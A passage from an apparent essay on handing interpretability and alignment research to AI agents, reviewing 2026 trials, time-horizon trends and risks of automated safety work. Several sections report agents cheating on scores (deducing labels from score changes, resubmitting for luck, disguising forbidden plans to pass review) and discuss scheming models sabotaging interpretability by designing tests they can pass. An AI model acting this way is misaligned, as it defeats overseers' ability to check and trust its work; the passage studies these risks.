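Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies control the compute and, if AI could automate research, would devote more of it to their own projects than to public sale, so outside projects could not compete. Wentworth pointed out that only one company has to keep selling access for outsiders to have it. Another commenter thought all the companies might stop selling access, for example once their models became dangerous enough if used by hackers. This commenter also expected even a 90-day delay in getting the best model to matter a great deal once progress sped up.

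Charbel-Raphaël Segerie disagreed with Nesov and guessed that short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. People who do this research have less time to monitor existing systems or work on policy. Researchers also have a motive to believe an argument that justifies what they already do. If their ideas are wrong, AI systems that continue the work might build on the mistake.

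Interpretability researchers have some experience with this last problem. Much of the field spent years building on an example of superposition that Cammarata now thinks he and Olah misread. AI agents that learned from the same literature might well have repeated the error.

Still, someone can accept Segerie's estimate and find that the prospect of a handoff changes some close decisions. In the earlier example of a slow project and a quick one, the slow project needed a 25% chance of arriving in time to be the better choice if late results were worthless. If a handoff preserves a tenth of the slow project's value, that project needs only about a 17% chance. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect.

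### A plan for automating interpretability

*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a case study from 2025, describes how AI agents might invent new interpretability methods without people judging each attempt. The plan is to score each method by how much it helps with tasks its inventor has never seen.

One AI agent develops a method and runs it once on the model under study. This produces some description of the model, in the way that a sparse autoencoder produces a list of features. A second agent then attempts a set of tasks with the description and without it. The method's score is

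score = average over unseen tasks of *R*(gain in performance, compute saved)

where *R* rises with both quantities.

The tasks are predictions about the model that would take a lot of compute to make just by running it. One is to estimate how well the model could perform with the best possible prompt. Another is to predict which of a set of examples would improve the model most if developers trained it on them. Researchers would find the true answers once, by brute force, and reuse them to score every method. The author expects about 25 tasks to be enough. The first agent doesn't know which tasks are coming, so a probe trained for one of them would help it little, and it has to find structure in the network that is useful for many purposes.

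An AI judge can't set the scores, because the agents would learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of explaining the network. This rules out some of the tasks that matter most for safety. For example, researchers want a method for finding situations where a model behaves badly, but somebody has to judge what counts as bad behaviour.

The author also considers scoring explanations with a refined version of ARC's count of coincidences, which would reward the simplest adequate explanation. The task-based approach seems more likely to work because it doesn't need a theoretical breakthrough first.

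Even if agents learn to beat human-designed methods by a wide margin, they may not produce anything people can understand. The author gives these odds for where progress would stall for a year after the first success.

| Outcome | Odds |
|---|---|
| Full understanding of the network, in concepts that correspond to human ones | 5% |
| An explanation of much of the network's performance, with a shortfall worth about a factor of ten in compute | 35% |
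| A collection of separate tools for separate tasks, with no systematic insight for people to build on | 25% |
| Methods that use only the model's behaviour win on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

Only the first outcome would satisfy the most ambitious researchers, and the author considers it close to solving the alignment problem. The second would be useful only in some cases. It might help show whether a model is failing a test on purpose, since that depends on much the same structure as predicting the model's best performance. The author doubts that it would reveal a plan that unfolds over much longer texts than any in the training tasks.

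The case study doesn't extend to most other alignment research. When the purpose of the work is to define a vague concept, such as power-seeking, nobody can specify in advance how to score the results.

### Are AI systems capable enough yet?

The author assumed that inventing new approaches to interpretability would require AI that can do tasks that would take a person 40 to 1,000 hours. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every 100 to 250 days, AI will reach that level between 2027 and 2030, with 66% confidence.

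A model's 50% time horizon, as defined in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 with results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

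A working week is about 40 hours, so AI has reached the bottom of the case study's range slightly before 2027. The top of the range is 25 times longer, which is 4.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would get there in about 17 months, or around April 2028. At the slowest rate in the forecast, it would take until early 2030. The current pace is close to the forecast's fastest rate.

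ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis was done, but that the lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size would move the dates by only about four months.

Long tasks are also scarce, which makes the newest results noisy. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that AI systems could go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold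 increases.

A larger doubt is that most of the tasks behind METR's trend have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. For its November update, METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a separate test on everyday work at the research group Epoch AI, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

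These weaknesses matter for a handoff because, in the case study's plan, AI agents invent the methods but somebody has to design the tasks used to score those methods. AI systems may already be able to do 40 hours of experiments against a good test but still be unable to design one.

### Trials of automated research

In 2026 several groups let AI agents do real alignment research and measured the results.

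Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The measure of success was

gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

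The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, though a second method failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For instance, the scoring system allowed unlimited submissions, so agents changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct labels from how the score moved.

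Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a broader test with stricter precautions. They chose ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and vulnerability to jailbreaks. For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train it out of a small model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores on several benchmarks but did not know about another, hidden benchmark. A method failed if it made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

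For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on the hidden benchmark, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for the same benchmarks. On all seven failures they covered, the agents' best method beat the best human one, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

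Part of the study bears on Nesov's argument. In 30 runs, the agents started from a researcher's written idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. This doesn't show that AI researchers can do without people's unfinished work, because all the agents also began with a survey of earlier research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement instead of 29.4%. One run of each kind is weak evidence, but it suggests that decades of human literature may be more useful to an AI researcher than one more human idea.

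Wen and colleagues found that nine agents that each received a different, deliberately vague direction made much faster progress than nine that received none, because the undirected agents soon settled on the same few approaches. Chen and colleagues gave five agents different human ideas to start from and saw no benefit. Neither study tested agents in a neglected field with little literature and no agreed measure of success, which is where Nesov expects human groundwork to matter most.

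Only one of the 2026 trials was about interpretability. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents a concept, such as text written in Portuguese, and asked each to find the feature that best represented it among the 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2, an open Google model. The agents wrote their own test sentences, looked at which features responded and submitted one. For Portuguese, they had to avoid features that merely respond to English text about Portuguese. Tan and colleagues compared the agents' choices with those of human experts across 20 concepts.

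| Measure | Human experts | Best agent on that measure |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds, compared with others | 100 | 75.35 |
| Whether it separates the concept from similar text | 98.92 | 92.91 |
| Whether amplifying it makes the model express the concept | 57.75 | 31.47 |
| Overall score of the best single agent | 85.56 | 65.82 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that recognises a concept, but much worse at finding one that steers the model. They often misread their own measurements. The steering result is a little unfair, because the agents' tools showed only how features responded to text and didn't let them try steering before they submitted. The task is also a small part of interpretability research, since somebody had already built the autoencoder, chosen the concepts and decided what a good feature would do.

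The trial somewhat supports Wentworth, since researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran it with commercially available agents and an open model. Outsiders can already use AI for interpretability research, at least when they don't need the weights of the most capable models.

People still seem to matter most at the beginning of a project. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people and agents create benchmarks together and found that people were still pivotal in coming up with ideas. This agrees with METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations.

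### Why mathematics is easier to hand over

AI systems have already finished some work that people left incomplete in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence, using a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Its system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Scott Aaronson, who helped pose the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that experts had read and understood it. Later that month Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have Lean versions, as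 Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Nesov hoped for handoffs like these, in which AI systems solve problems that people had stated precisely but failed to solve.

Lean accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. A mathematician can therefore establish that a theorem is true without understanding the proof or trusting the AI that wrote it, as long as Lean works properly and the formal statement matches what people meant.

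A program can check a formal proof line by line and find the step that fails, but no program can check an explanation of a network this way. Suppose an AI system reports that a certain circuit makes a model deceive its users. People would have to decide what counts as deception, then switch the circuit off and see whether the deception stops. They can do this only for the examples they have, and the model might deceive people by another route on different inputs. A faulty explanation may therefore pass every test that anyone thinks of.

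*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree about it, as with proving a theorem. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria. Many are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but for some research tasks human judgement is systematically wrong. The paper's example is nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed in an invisible substance that carried light waves, despite a lack of evidence for it.

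Some interpretability results can be checked objectively. For example, ARC's researchers estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, and anyone can compare the estimate with the network's measured accuracy. An AI could work on that problem without people having to trust it. But most people want to know whether a model is safe to use, and answering that also requires judgement about what the checkable results imply.

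### If capabilities research speeds up first

Handing interpretability research to AI systems helps only if they finish it before AI-driven capabilities research produces systems too dangerous to control. Suppose interpretability needs ten more years of work at human speed, and dangerous systems need four. If AI makes both kinds of research five times faster, the dangerous systems still come first, in less than ten months, while interpretability takes two years. For interpretability to finish first, its speedup would have to be more than two and a half times that of capabilities research.

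AI systems may speed up safety research less than capabilities research. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities researchers can train a model, measure its performance, make a change and repeat. Safety researchers can't put a model in a position to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so they rely on indirect tests. Chen and colleagues' agents could try many ideas because testing each one took half an hour of training, but they worry that more serious failures may appear only after a model has been working for days. They expect alignment to keep improving, perhaps more slowly than capabilities.

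Capabilities research has already accelerated. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but added that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be read in several ways. Nobody has published a comparable figure for interpretability.

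Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that designing and running alignment experiments takes nearly the same skills as designing and running capabilities experiments, so companies will build AI that can do it anyway and safety researchers don't need to hurry them. Conceptual work, which includes deciding what to measure, will be harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt would therefore put more effort into choosing the measurements that automated experiments will need.

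Companies also have commercial reasons to automate interpretability. According to the case study, it should help them improve their own models' performance and find jailbreaks. This might narrow the gap, though it would favour the kinds of interpretability that have commercial uses.

### If the researcher is what needs checking

People want interpretability because they can't be sure that a capable AI is trustworthy. If that AI does the interpretability research, they may have to trust it before they have any way to check it. A scheming model could sabotage the work, for instance by developing a test that it can pass.

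Bowkis and colleagues think automated research could mislead people even if no model is scheming. They imagine each generation of AI helping to assess the next. Training rewards research that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a human reviewer might not look for, such as giving a test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.

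Their third concern is that AI researchers built from the same model share the same blind spots. Suppose that three checks each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the checks are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they have the same blind spots, all three will miss it one time in ten, so the two extra checks make people more confident without making the flaw more likely to be caught. Human researchers share assumptions too, but they aren't copies of one another, so they are less likely to all miss the same flaw.

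Chen and colleagues' study has a version of this problem. They monitored 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In two-thirds of those cases, the agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by luck. In others, they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past review. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported. But Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the cheating, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that one copy of the model could catch in another. *Aligning Autoresearch* found that current agents are not good enough at locating such hacks, which is a reason to think the true rate is higher.

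The case study expresses the hope that AI will become able to do interpretability research while people can still control it by watching its behaviour. People could then use the results to build stronger checks before they need them, which might make the problem manageable. The present may fit this description fairly well, since METR thinks that today's models pose little risk of catastrophe mainly because their capabilities are limited. But AISI has found that several properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, so the opportunity may not last long.

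Checking also limits how much time a handoff can save. If people need a quarter of a programme's original total time for checking, even instantaneous AI research would make the whole programme only four times faster.

### What people could prepare now

AI agents have done best where people had already stated a problem clearly and built a test for it. Interpretability has few problems as clearly stated as a mathematical conjecture. ARC's small-network problems are an exception, because each has a definition of success that leaves little room for dispute. Researchers could write more problems like these for larger networks and for weaker kinds of understanding. Such problems would also help human researchers if AI researchers took a long time to arrive.

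Tests take longer to prepare than problem statements. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single benchmark didn't generalise, so AI researchers will need several benchmarks for each problem, some of which people will have to keep hidden. The case study needs tasks whose answers come from brute-force calculations that take a lot of compute, and people can do those calculations before any capable AI researcher exists. They can also train models to have hidden objectives, as Marks and colleagues did for their auditing game, and check whether an AI researcher's new method finds them.

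Wen and colleagues recommend keeping full records of research, including failures. Scientists usually publish only what worked, so the next researcher, human or AI, may repeat the same mistakes. For conceptual work, Cotton-Barratt suggests collecting examples of good reasoning to train AI on and designing benchmarks to measure progress. Even a good idea for a benchmark would be useful, since AI agents could build the benchmark later.

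Some data will be impossible to collect later. A commenter on Nesov's post gave the example of ageing research, where AI may analyse the data very quickly but can't go back and follow people for thirty years. Interpretability researchers rarely have to wait that long for anything. The nearest equivalent may be evidence of real misbehaviour, together with a working copy of the model responsible. The outside investigators of OpenAI's July incident couldn't run the main model, and unless someone has kept a copy, a better AI researcher in 2028 won't be able to run it either.
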